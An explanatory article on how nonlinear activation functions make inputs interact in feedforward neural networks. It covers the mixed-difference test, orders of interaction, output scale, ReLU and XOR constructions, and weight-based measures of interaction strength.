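# How nonlinear activation functions make inputs interact in neural networks, and how to read the interactions from the weights

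## What does it mean for two inputs to interact?

Two inputs to a function interact when their joint effect on the output is not the sum of their separate effects. A neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers, its inputs, into an output by computing weighted sums, passing each through a simple nonlinear function, and repeating this several times. Statisticians have tested for interactions since the 1920s, often in models where the analyst specifies beforehand which ones to look for. A neural network instead learns interactions from the data during training and stores them in its weights, mixed in with everything else it has learned.

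For example, longitude and latitude interact in predicting house prices. Li, Jaekel and Dellen (2026), in *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks*, train networks on the California Housing dataset, which has 20,640 observations from US census data. The output is median house value, and the eight inputs include longitude and latitude. A house's longitude alone is a poor guide to its price, because one line of longitude crosses both expensive coast and cheap desert, but the two coordinates together give its location. Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, found a strong interaction between longitude and latitude in these data, meaning that the effect of location can't be written as an effect of latitude plus an effect of longitude. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in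 *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, found the same interaction by inspecting the weights of a trained network.

Most explanations of a model's prediction give each input one score, and these scores do not show how inputs interact. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts bike rentals from inputs including wind speed and temperature. If the model's sensitivity to wind changes with temperature, each input can still be given a score, but nobody could detect the dependence from the scores. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) classifies the ways other inputs can change one input's effect, which include amplifying it, switching it off and reversing its direction. For example, if a treatment's effect is reversed for some patients, someone who acts on its average effect will harm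 them.

People can also check a model's interactions against what they already know. A doctor, for example, can compare the interactions in a risk model with the medical literature. Sometimes interactions reveal something new. In records of House Finch sightings in the north-eastern United States, Sorokina and colleagues found that year interacted with location. This is unusual for a bird population, and the explanation was an eye disease spreading slowly across the region. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) examines how interactions affect the amount of computation that a guaranteed explanation of a model requires.

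### The network as a formula

The networks in question are feedforward networks, in which numbers flow from input to output without loops. With L layers between input and output, and in the notation of Tsang and colleagues, such a network is

h⁽⁰⁾ = x

h⁽ˡ⁾ = φ(W⁽ˡ⁾h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾) for l = 1, …, L

y = wʸ · h⁽ᴸ⁾ + bʸ

The vector x holds the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on. Each entry of h⁽ˡ⁾ is the value of one hidden unit, a node between input and output. The unit multiplies every number in the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation, and applying the activation function φ to it gives the unit's value. The matrix W⁽ˡ⁾ has one row of weights for each hidden unit in layer l, and b⁽ˡ⁾ has one bias for each. The output y is one more weighted sum, with no φ applied to it.

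Training sets the weights and biases, while φ stays fixed. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. Without φ, the layers together would compute a single weighted sum of the inputs, and no inputs would interact.

### The definition and a test for pairs

"Not the sum of their separate effects" needs a precise form that also covers three or more inputs. Take a set I of at least two inputs. The set is not an interaction of a function f if f equals a sum of functions, one for each input in I, where the function belonging to input i leaves xᵢ out:

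f(x) = Σ fᵢ(all inputs except xᵢ), summed over the i in I

If no such functions exist, I is an interaction. Sorokina and colleagues use this definition, as do Tsang and colleagues. For a pair, it means that x₁ and x₂ interact if f cannot be written as the sum of a function that doesn't use x₁ and a function that doesn't use x₂. Both functions can take any form and use any of the other inputs.

A function can be curved in each input without the inputs interacting. Liu (2018), in *Neural Interaction Detector*, gives the example of log x₁ + log x₂, which has no interactions because it is a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. An interaction also doesn't have to be a product. The two inputs interact in sin(x₁ + x₂), and an analyst who only tries adding an x₁x₂ term to a model may miss interactions like this.

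One cannot search through all possible functions fᵢ. For a pair, fortunately, a test exists that needs only a few values of f. Choose a starting value and a new value for each of the two inputs, s₁ and t₁ for the first, s₂ and t₂ for the second, and hold all other inputs fixed. The mixed difference is the output with both inputs changed, minus the two outputs with one changed, plus the output with neither changed:

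Δ = f(t₁, t₂) − f(t₁, s₂) − f(s₁, t₂) + f(s₁, s₂)

Suppose the pair does not interact, so that f is a part depending on x₁ plus a part depending on x₂. The first part contributes its value at t₁ once with a plus and once with a minus, and the same for its value at s₁. The second part cancels likewise, and Δ is zero. The reverse holds too. If Δ is zero for every choice of values, then keeping s₁ and s₂ fixed and rearranging gives

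f(t₁, t₂) = f(t₁, s₂) + f(s₁, t₂) − f(s₁, s₂)

in which the first term varies only with t₁, the second only with t₂, and the third with neither. That is exactly the split in the definition. So a pair interacts if and only if its mixed difference is nonzero somewhere.

For x₁x₂, the four terms factor into (t₁ − s₁)(t₂ − s₂), which is nonzero whenever both inputs change. For example, going from (1, 1) to (2, 3) gives 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. For log x₁ + log x₂, the same move gives log 6 − log 2 − log 3 + log 1 = 0, as does every other move. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) describes the test geometrically. The four input settings are the corners of a rectangle, the outputs are heights above them, and Δ is zero when a flat plane passes through all four heights.

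A mixed difference of zero at one point doesn't prove that two inputs don't interact. The inputs x₁ and x₂ interact in both x₁²x₂ and x₁x₂x₃, but the first function has a mixed difference of zero when x₁ moves from −1 to 1, and the second has one whenever x₃ is zero. Testing a trained network therefore requires many points. Li and colleagues average the absolute mixed difference over many pairs of an input and a reference point. If f is smooth, one can instead shrink the steps and check whether the second derivative of f with respect to x₁ and x₂ is zero everywhere. *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) states the test in this form.

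### Orders of interaction and main effects

The order of an interaction is the number of inputs in it. Tsang and colleagues illustrate this with

f(x) = x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

This function has a pairwise (order 2) interaction between x₁ and x₂ and an order 3 interaction among x₂, x₃ and x₄. The set {1, 2, 3} is not an interaction, because the first term leaves out x₃ and the second leaves out x₁.

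Because {2, 3, 4} is an interaction, the pairs {2, 3}, {2, 4} and {3, 4} are interactions too. In general, an interaction of order d can exist only if all its subsets of order d − 1 are interactions. To see why, suppose {2, 3} were not an interaction. Then f would be the sum of a function without x₂ and a function without x₃. We can add a third function, without x₄, that is zero everywhere. This makes f a sum of three functions that each leave out one of x₂, x₃ and x₄, so {2, 3, 4} would not be an interaction either. The same argument works for a set of any size.

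Three inputs can all interact in pairs without having an interaction of order 3. Sorokina and colleagues give the example x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃, where every pair interacts but no term contains all three inputs.

Because of the subset property, a search for interactions can start with the pairs and go on to a triple only when all three of its pairs interact. This saves a great deal of work, since eight inputs form 28 pairs but 247 sets of two or more, and thirty inputs form over a billion such sets. It saves less when many of the inputs interact with one another. On data from a simulated robot arm with eight joints, Sorokina and colleagues found that six of the joint angles formed a single interaction of order 6, and they had to test every triple, quadruple and quintuple of those angles before reaching it.

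The part of an output that depends on one input alone is that input's main effect. How much of a function counts as main effect is partly a matter of convention, even though the existence of an interaction is not. The product x₁x₂ also equals

(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ¼

which has the same interaction and two main effects besides. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, settle the matter by giving as much as possible to the additive part. They take the sum of separate functions that comes closest to f in mean squared error over the data, and call the remainder the pure interaction. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rewritten product above is that split, and the main effects carry six sevenths of the variance. Spread the same inputs evenly between −1 and 1 and the main effects vanish,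 leaving the whole of x₁x₂ as pure interaction. A weak interaction in this sense may then say more about the range of the data than about the function.

### The scale of the output

Whether two inputs interact depends on which quantity we treat as the output. For example, positive inputs x₁ and x₂ interact in the product x₁x₂ but not in its logarithm, log x₁ + log x₂.

Epidemiologists have argued over this for decades, because they can report a risk as a difference or as a ratio. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses data on lung cancer in which the risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The mixed difference is 4.5 − 0.95 − 0.67 + 0.11 = 2.99 percentage points, a clear positive interaction. In ratios, asbestos alone multiplied the risk by 6.1 and smoking alone by 8.6. Together they multiplied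 it by 40.9, which is less than the product of the two factors, about 53, so the interaction in the logarithm of the risk is negative. In a large study of US insulation workers that *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* reviews, one exposure alone multiplied the risk by about 10, the other by about 5, and both together by about 50, so the interaction on the logarithmic scale is close to zero. VanderWeele and Knol point out that if both exposures have any effect, they must interact on at least one of the two scales, so saying that two things interact is not very informative without naming the scale.

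Classifiers have the same problem. A network that sorts cases into two classes usually computes a score s, called the logit, and turns it into a probability with the squashing function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose two inputs each take the value 0 or 1 and the logit is b + 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is additive. The probabilities are as follows.

| b | Both inputs 0 | One input 1 | Both inputs 1 | Mixed difference of the probability |
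|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.280 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | −0.280 |

Whether the interaction in the probability is positive, negative, or absent at these four points depends only on the constant b. The interaction comes entirely from the S-shape of the squashing function. *Non-significant p-values?* describes this effect for logistic regression, where a model with only main effects still shows interactions in its predicted probabilities. *Interactions between latent variables in count regression models* describes it for count models.

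Some interactions remain under any such change of scale. Raising x₁ raises the product x₁x₂ when x₂ is positive and lowers it when x₂ is negative. An increasing transformation of the output preserves these directions. In an additive function, the direction of x₁'s effect never depends on x₂, so no increasing transformation can make the product additive if x₂ can take either sign.

The right scale depends on the purpose. VanderWeele and Knol favour differences for decisions about treatment. If a drug raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 10% in another, the ratio is 2.5 in both, but treating a hundred people cures three more in the first group and six more in the second. Someone who acts on a classifier's probabilities has a similar reason to use the probability scale, and *How do features act in an individual prediction?* measures effects on that scale. Tsang,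 Rambhatla and Liu take the logit as the output. The logit seems the better choice for reading weights, since it is the y of the network formula, and the squashing function would add interactions between inputs that don't interact in the logit.

### Interaction is not correlation

In statistics, interaction is a property of the function from inputs to output. It differs from correlation, the tendency of two inputs to rise and fall together, which is a property of the data and can be computed without any model or output. For example, x₁ and x₂ interact in the function x₁x₂ even if they are independent, but they do not interact in x₁ + x₂, however strongly they correlate.

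Interaction and correlation are easy to confuse because both affect how well inputs predict together. Interacting inputs predict more together than the sum of what they predict separately, while correlated inputs often duplicate each other's information. In a house-price example from König and colleagues, nearness to the ocean is a useful predictor alone, but longitude and latitude can replace it. The two effects can also cancel. König and colleagues construct a case with y = x₁ + x₂ + √6·x₁x₂ and a correlation of 0.5 between the inputs, where each input alone explains half the variance of y and the two together explain all of it. The same is true of y = x₁ + x₂ with uncorrelated inputs, so a measure of predictive power cannot distinguish the two cases.

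Correlation also makes real interactions harder to find. If x₃ is nearly a copy of x₂, a model can use either one, and a true interaction between x₁ and x₂ may be split between the pairs (x₁, x₂) and (x₁, x₃). Sorokina and colleagues remove redundant inputs before they test for interactions.

Correlation between inputs can also produce false interactions, as Friedman and Popescu warn. Suppose a price depends on the square of a house's floor area, and the data contain two almost identical measurements of that area, x₁ and x₂. Then x₁², which has no interaction, and x₁x₂, which has one, fit the data about equally well, and a network may learn either. Even if we read the network's weights correctly, we could therefore find an interaction that the housing market does not have.

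## Why does a nonlinear activation function make inputs interact?

Inputs interact in a neural network because the activation function φ is not a straight line. To see this, consider what a network would compute without φ. Each layer would be an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, and two such layers in a row give

W⁽²⁾(W⁽¹⁾x + b⁽¹⁾) + b⁽²⁾ = (W⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾)x + (W⁽²⁾b⁽¹⁾ + b⁽²⁾)

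The right-hand side is one matrix times x plus one constant vector, so the two layers have collapsed into one. Each further layer collapses in the same way, and the whole network, however deep, computes

y = c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …

This is a sum of separate effects, so every mixed difference is zero and no inputs interact.

For example, if two hidden units are h₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and h₂ = 3x₁ − x₂, and the output is y = 2h₁ + h₂, then y = 5x₁ + 3x₂. Both inputs feed both hidden units, but raising x₁ by one adds 5 to y whatever x₂ is.

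Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017) point out in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that stacking layers without activation functions can save weights, even though it doesn't let the network compute any new functions. For example, the discrete Fourier transform, which splits a signal of n numbers into frequencies, takes n² weights in a single layer but only about n log n when spread over several.

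### One hidden unit

Now put φ back and take a single hidden unit with two inputs:

h = φ(a), where a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Suppose first that φ is smooth. If x₁ rises slightly, h changes at the rate w₁φ′(a), where φ′(a) is the slope of φ at the current pre-activation. Changing x₂ moves the pre-activation to another point on the curve. If φ has a different slope there, the same change in x₁ now has a different effect on h, so the inputs interact. Differentiating w₁φ′(a) with respect to x₂ gives the size of the interaction for small changes:

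∂²h/∂x₁∂x₂ = w₁w₂φ″(a)

The second derivative φ″ measures how fast the slope of φ changes, so the interaction is zero wherever φ is locally straight. It is zero everywhere if either weight is zero, because the unit's output then doesn't depend on that input. Other inputs only shift the pre-activation, as a change in the bias would.

The formula also gives the interaction's sign. If φ curves upward, as an exponential does, φ″ is positive, so the mixed difference for an increase in both inputs is positive when the two weights have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. A negative weight from the unit to the output reverses the sign.

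If both weights are nonzero, the pre-activation can take any value. The unit is therefore additive everywhere only if φ″ is zero everywhere, which makes φ a straight line. The same holds for activation functions with kinks, which have no second derivative at some points, but the proof needs the mixed difference. Let p be the pre-activation before any change, and let s and t be the amounts that the changes in x₁ and x₂ add to it. Then

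Δ = φ(p + s + t) − φ(p + s) − φ(p + t) + φ(p)

With nonzero weights, we can choose inputs that give p, s and t any values we like. Suppose Δ is always zero. Setting p = 0 and writing g(s) for φ(s) − φ(0), we get

g(s + t) = g(s) + g(t)

So g(2) is twice g(1), g(½) is half of g(1), and g(q) = q·g(1) for every fraction q. If φ is continuous, g must follow the same straight line between the fractions, so φ is affine. Therefore, any continuous activation function other than a straight line makes two inputs interact somewhere, if both have nonzero weights into the unit.

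In a network with several units, the interactions from different units can cancel. For example, x₁ and x₂ interact in ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and also in ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), but subtracting the second from the first gives x₁ + x₂, which is additive. Tsang and colleagues therefore claim only that a shared hidden unit creates an interaction "in most cases". Exact cancellation requires matching weights, which training is unlikely to produce by chance, but partial cancellation can happen without them.

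### ReLU and the exclusive or

ReLU is flat for negative pre-activations and has slope 1 for positive ones, with a kink at zero. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist, so all of the interaction comes from the kink. The table below gives the values of five ReLU units when each input is 0 or 1.

| Hidden unit | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | Mixed difference |
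|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each either 0 or 1. In ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), setting one input to 1 raises the pre-activation only to 0, the kink where ReLU starts to increase, while setting both to 1 raises it to 1. The unit's output therefore equals the product x₁x₂, which is also the logical "and" of the two inputs.

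When x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, the pre-activations of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) at the four corners are 0, 1, 1 and 2. ReLU leaves all of them unchanged, so the unit behaves like the additive function x₁ + x₂. With a bias of −2, the pre-activations are all zero or negative, so the unit outputs 0 at every corner. The mixed difference is zero in both cases. It is nonzero only if the kink passes through the inside of the rectangle formed by the four corners.

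The two inputs of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) still interact by the definition, because the mixed difference is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2 when both move from −1 to 1. In practice, the interaction matters only if the data lie on both sides of the kink. The weights w₁ and w₂ alone don't determine this, because the bias shifts the kink. The first four units in the table, for example, have the same weights and differ only in their biases.

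One such unit is enough to compute the exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. According to *Chapter 8* of an online university course, XOR is the simplest Boolean function that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute, and this result helped bring on a period of low funding and interest in neural networks from about 1969 to 1986. A single-layer perceptron computes one weighted sum and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. It cannot compute XOR because a weighted sum has a mixed difference of zero, which means that its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to the same total as its values at (0, 0) and (1, 1). To compute XOR, the first two values would have to be above the threshold and the last two could not be, so the first total would have to be larger.

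With a ReLU unit, the solution is

XOR(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The sum x₁ + x₂ is 0, 1, 1 and 2 at the corners, and the ReLU term subtracts 2 at the last corner, leaving 0, 1, 1 and 0. The mixed difference is −2, all from the ReLU term. A network with one hidden layer can compute the sum with a second unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂), because the sum is never negative here.

XOR also shows how much of a function a network can fail to represent without interactions. If the two inputs are independent and each is equally often 0 and 1, the average output is ½ whether x₁ is 0 or 1, and the same is true for x₂. So neither input has a main effect, even though the two together determine the output.

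### Which orders each activation function allows

The derivation for two inputs extends to more. Differentiating a unit with respect to three of its inputs gives w₁w₂w₃φ‴(a). Differentiating it with respect to d of its inputs gives the product of their weights and the d-th derivative of φ at a. A unit with a smooth φ can therefore produce an interaction of order d only if the d-th derivative of φ is nonzero somewhere.

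| Activation function | Second derivative | Orders one unit can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Square, a² | 2 everywhere | 2 only |
| Cube, a³ | 6a | 2 and 3 |
| Exponential, eᵃ | eᵃ, always positive | Every order |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) | Positive below a = 0, zero there, negative above | Every order |
| ReLU | Zero except at the kink | Every order |

Squaring a sum of inputs produces only pairwise interactions. With three inputs, (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² expands into three squares, which are main effects, plus the pairwise products 2x₁x₂ + 2x₁x₃ + 2x₂x₃. No term contains all three inputs, so there is no interaction of order 3.

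The exponential turns sums into products, since e^(x₁ + x₂) = e^(x₁)·e^(x₂). When two inputs of an exponential unit go from 0 to 1, their mixed difference is eᵇ(e^(w₁) − 1)(e^(w₂) − 1), and each further input included in the difference adds a factor of the same form. This interaction also depends on the scale used for the unit's output, because the logarithm of the output is additive in the inputs.

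The sigmoid is steepest at its midpoint, a = 0, so φ″ is zero there. A sigmoid unit whose pre-activation stays near zero is almost linear, and pairs of its inputs barely interact. The pairwise interaction is strongest at pre-activations of about ±1.3, where φ″ reaches about ±0.096. The sigmoid curves upward below the midpoint and downward above it, and the two sides are symmetric. This is why the probability from the previous section's classifier had a mixed difference of zero for b = −2. Its pre-activations at the four corners were −2, 0, 0 and 2, so the upward and downward curves cancelled exactly. Three inputs can still interact at the midpoint, because the third derivative there is −1/8.

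ReLU has no useful derivatives, but an example shows that it allows every order. For d inputs that are each 0 or 1, the unit

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d − (d − 1))

is 1 if all the inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. It therefore equals the product of all d inputs, which is an interaction of order d. A sigmoid unit can do nearly the same. Lin and colleagues put the threshold half a unit higher, at a sum of d − ½, and multiply the pre-activation by a large number β. With β = 20, the unit's value is 0.99995 if all the inputs are 1 and less than 0.00005 otherwise.

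When φ is a polynomial, adding layers raises the limit on the order of interactions. If φ has degree k, each unit in the first hidden layer is a polynomial of degree k in the inputs. A term of degree k contains at most k different inputs, so no interaction in this layer has an order above k. The second layer applies φ to sums of these polynomials, which gives degree k², and L layers give degree kᴸ. With a square activation function, four layers allow interactions among up to 16 inputs. *NN2Poly* (2021) describes a method that replaces each activation function in a trained network with a polynomial. With degree 3 and four hidden layers, the resulting polynomial has degree 3⁴ = 81, though in practice the coefficients of the high-order terms tend to be close to zero.

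*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to control the order of interactions in a network that predicts which of several alternatives people choose. In the simplest version, the inputs are bits that mark which alternatives are on offer, and φ is a square. Squaring a bit returns the same bit, so the first layer creates no interactions, and L layers reach order 2ᴸ⁻¹. The researchers trained networks of different depths, with the same number of parameters, on random choice probabilities for sets of 15 alternatives, which can contain interactions up to order 14. The error fell markedly as depth increased to five layers, where the limit is order 16, and hardly at all after that. Extra width did not compensate for having too few layers.

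Because most activation functions allow interactions of every order, an ordinary network can learn interactions that the data do not contain. Zhang and colleagues tested this on synthetic choices with no interactions above order 2. They trained an ordinary network, removed its interactions above a chosen order, and measured the remaining model's error by its negative log-likelihood, where lower is better.

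| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, orders up to 2 kept | 0.764 |
| Ordinary network, orders up to 3 kept | 1.643 |
| Ordinary network, orders up to 6 kept | 0.328 |
| Ordinary network, orders up to 9 kept | 0.091 |
| DeepHalo, limited to order 2 in training | 0.092 |

The ordinary network predicted as well as DeepHalo only when its high-order interactions were included. Training had fitted the terms of different orders together, so removing some of them made predictions from the rest less accurate.

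High-order interactions can nevertheless contribute little to a network's output. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) computed the quadratic function closest to a trained network. This quadratic has no interactions above order 2, but it explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs.

Di Sarra and Roudi (2026), in *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, found that high-order interactions are usually weak in random networks too. A restricted Boltzmann machine assigns a probability to every pattern of a set of bits. The logarithm of this probability has the form of a network with one hidden layer, with φ replaced by a function K that depends on the type of hidden unit. For the units they call linear, K is quadratic and the interactions stop at pairs. For the units they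 call ReLU and step units, interactions of every order exist, but with random weights they mostly get weaker as the order rises. With exponential units, however, each additional input multiplies the interaction by e^w − 1, so interactions get stronger with order once the weights are large enough for this factor to exceed 1 on average.

In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) consider interactions of all orders a major obstacle to interpreting networks. They study layers that multiply two weighted sums directly, which produce only pairwise terms.

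### Multiplying two numbers with four units

An ordinary layer can also multiply, at least approximately. Lin and colleagues construct a gate that takes two numbers u and v and has a single hidden layer of four units. The pre-activations are u + v, −u − v, u − v and v − u, and the output is

m(u, v) = [φ(u + v) + φ(−u − v) − φ(u − v) − φ(v − u)] / (4φ″(0))

The numerator is the mixed difference of the unit φ(x₁ + x₂) when x₁ moves from −u to u and x₂ moves from −v to v. For small moves, this is roughly the second derivative times the two step sizes, or φ″(0)·2u·2v. Dividing by 4φ″(0) leaves approximately uv.

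To find the error, expand φ around zero:

φ(a) = φ(0) + φ′(0)a + φ″(0)a²/2 + φ‴(0)a³/6 + φ⁗(0)a⁴/24 + …

The constant appears twice with a plus and twice with a minus, so it cancels. The terms in a and a³ cancel because the pre-activations come in pairs of opposite sign. The square terms give φ″(0)[(u + v)² − (u − v)²] = 4φ″(0)uv, which is the product we want. The first error comes from the fourth-power terms, and the result is

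m(u, v) ≈ uv·[1 + (u² + v²)·φ⁗(0)/(6φ″(0))]

An example is softplus, φ(a) = ln(1 + eᵃ), a smooth version of ReLU that replaces the kink with a gradual bend. Its second derivative at zero is ¼, so the denominator of the gate is 1. For u = v = 0.5, the numerator is

softplus(1) + softplus(−1) − 2·softplus(0) = 1.3133 + 0.3133 − 1.3863 = 0.2402

after rounding, while the true product is 0.25.

Rescaling the weights makes the gate more accurate. Dividing all the incoming weights by 10 makes the pre-activations ten times smaller, and multiplying the outgoing weights by 100 restores the size of the output. The relative error falls by a factor of about 100, and the softplus gate now gives 0.2499. In principle, the same four units can reach any accuracy, but the outgoing weights grow without limit, and Lin and colleagues note that training cannot reach arbitrarily large weights. *Approximation with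 SiLU Networks* (2025) gives a similar four-unit construction for SiLU, a smooth activation function that multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input. For the sigmoid, φ″(0) is zero, so the gate needs a bias that shifts all four units to a curved part of the function.

The construction does not work with ReLU, which has no second derivative at zero. But the numerator still has a simple form. Since ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a) = |a|, it equals

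|u + v| − |u − v| = 2·sign(uv)·min(|u|, |v|)

For example, u = 8 and v = 3 give 11 − 5 = 6, twice the smaller number. Half of this difference has the same sign as the product, is zero whenever the product is, and equals the product when each number is −1, 0 or 1. But it doesn't grow like a product, because doubling both inputs doubles it instead of quadrupling it. Rescaling cannot help, since shrinking the pre-activations of ReLU units shrinks their values in proportion. The softplus gate doesn't grow like a product for large inputs either, because softplus is then nearly the same as ReLU. Without rescaling, it gives 5.99 for 8 times 3 instead of 24.

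Lin and colleagues extend the gate to n numbers by using one hidden unit for every combination of plus and minus signs, which takes 2ⁿ units in a single layer. They prove that no single hidden layer can do it with fewer if φ is smooth and the approximation must reach any desired accuracy. A deep network can instead multiply the numbers in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. For 32 numbers, this takes 31 gates of four units each, or 124 units, compared with over four billion in one layer. The earlier examples don't need so many units because their inputs are bits, so the unit only has to be right at the corners.

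ReLU networks can approximate products closely if they have enough layers. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Approximation by Function Composition*, explain the standard method, which first computes squares. Let s be the tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes to 1. A layer of ReLU units can compute s exactly, and for x between 0 and 1,

x − x² = s(x)/4 + s(s(x))/16 + s(s(s(x)))/64 + …

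For x = ¼, the first two terms are 1/8 and 1/16 and all later terms are zero, so the sum is exactly 3/16. For other values of x, infinitely many terms may be nonzero, but each additional term divides the largest error by four. The product then follows from uv = [(u + v)² − (u − v)²]/4. *Knowledge Transfer for Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) gives a version whose output is exactly zero whenever either factor is zero.

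A ReLU network cannot multiply two arbitrary numbers u and v exactly, because the function it computes is made of flat pieces and uv is curved. But if one factor is always 0 or 1, a small ReLU network can multiply it exactly by any number in a bounded range, as *Exact ReLU realization of tensor-product refinement iterates* (2026) shows. That factor works as a switch that either passes the other number on unchanged or replaces it with zero.

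## How strong is the interaction made by one hidden unit?

Few weights in a trained network are exactly zero, so almost every hidden unit makes all of its inputs interact at least slightly. To find the interactions that matter, we have to measure how strong they are. Tsang and colleagues summarise the unit's weights for a set of inputs in one number, an average of their absolute values, and require three properties of it:

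1. The strength is zero if any of the weights is zero, because the unit then ignores that input.
2. The strength never falls when a weight grows.
3. The strength is less sensitive to the larger weights than to the smaller ones.

To see the reason for the third property, suppose one weight is large and the rest are near zero. The unit then depends almost entirely on one input, so increasing the large weight should add little interaction, while increasing the small weights should add more.

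Tsang and colleagues considered six averages. For two weights, the root mean square is the square root of their average square, the geometric mean is the square root of their product, and the harmonic mean is twice their product divided by their sum.

| Average | Weights 4 and 0 | Weights 4 and 1 | Weights 5 and 1 | Weights 4 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Root mean square | 2.83 | 2.92 | 3.61 | 3.16 |
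| Arithmetic mean | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 2 | 2.24 | 2.83 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 1.6 | 1.67 | 2.67 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

None of the six decreases when a weight increases. But the maximum, root mean square and arithmetic mean are positive for weights 4 and 0, where there is no interaction. They also lack the third property. If the weights are 4 and 1, adding 1 to the larger raises the arithmetic mean as much as adding 1 to the smaller, and raises the maximum and root mean square more.

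The geometric mean, harmonic mean and minimum have all three properties, though the geometric mean is a borderline case. It increases less when we add a fixed amount to the larger weight than when we add it to the smaller one, but doubling either weight increases it equally.

Tsang and colleagues made the final choice by experiment. They wrote ten functions of ten inputs with known interactions, such as

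1/(1 + x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) + √(e^(x₄ + x₅)) + |x₆ + x₇| + x₈x₉x₁₀

which has four. On each function they trained ten ordinary networks and ten networks with extra parts for the main effects. They then ranked the possible interactions using each average, and counted how many true interactions came before the first false one. The minimum gave the highest count. They later used the same ten functions to compare their method with others, which gives it some advantage in that comparison, though probably a small one with only six averages to choose from.

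### Why the smaller weight matters most

There is also a mathematical reason to prefer the minimum. Consider the unit ReLU(α₁x₁ + α₂x₂), with no bias and with both inputs between −1 and 1. The local formula w₁w₂φ″ is no help here, because all of the interaction comes from the kink. Tsang and colleagues instead take the quadratic function of x₁ and x₂ that comes closest to the unit in mean squared error over this square, and measure the interaction by the coefficient of x₁x₂, written β₅. Its size is

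|β₅| = (3/4)(1 − r²/5)·min(|α₁|, |α₂|)

where r is the smaller weight divided by the larger, both in absolute value.

To derive this, we can assume that both weights are positive, since reversing the sign of one input only reverses the sign of β₅. Let α₁ be the larger weight, and write t for α₁x₁ + α₂x₂. The other terms of the quadratic are a constant, x₁, x₂, x₁² and x₂². Multiplying any of them by x₁x₂ gives an odd power of x₁ or x₂, which averages to zero over the square. We can therefore fit β₅ separately from the other coefficients:

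β₅ = average of ReLU(t)·x₁x₂ / average of x₁²x₂²

The denominator is ⅓ · ⅓ = 1/9. In the numerator, we can write ReLU(t) as t/2 + |t|/2. The first part is a sum of separate effects and contributes nothing, which leaves

β₅ = (9/2) · average of |t|·x₁x₂

Now |t| = α₁|x₁ + c|, where c = rx₂ lies between −1 and 1. Averaging over x₁ first, and splitting the integral at the kink x₁ = −c, gives

average of |x₁ + c|·x₁ = c/2 − c³/6

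Next we replace c with rx₂, multiply by x₂ and average over x₂. The averages of x₂² and x₂⁴ are ⅓ and ⅕, so the result is r/6 − r³/30, which equals (r/6)(1 − r²/5). We then multiply by (9/2)α₁ and use α₁r = α₂ to get the formula.

| Weights | Size of β₅ | Minimum | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.7125 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 10 and 1 | 0.7485 | 1 | 1.82 | 3.16 |

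The factor in front of the minimum lies between 0.6 and 0.75, so the minimum is a good guide to the size of β₅. Raising one weight from 1 to 10 raises β₅ by only 25%, while the harmonic mean rises by 82% and the geometric mean more than triples. *Interpretable machine learning models via feature interaction discovery* (Tsang, 2020) uses both this analysis and the experiment to support the minimum.

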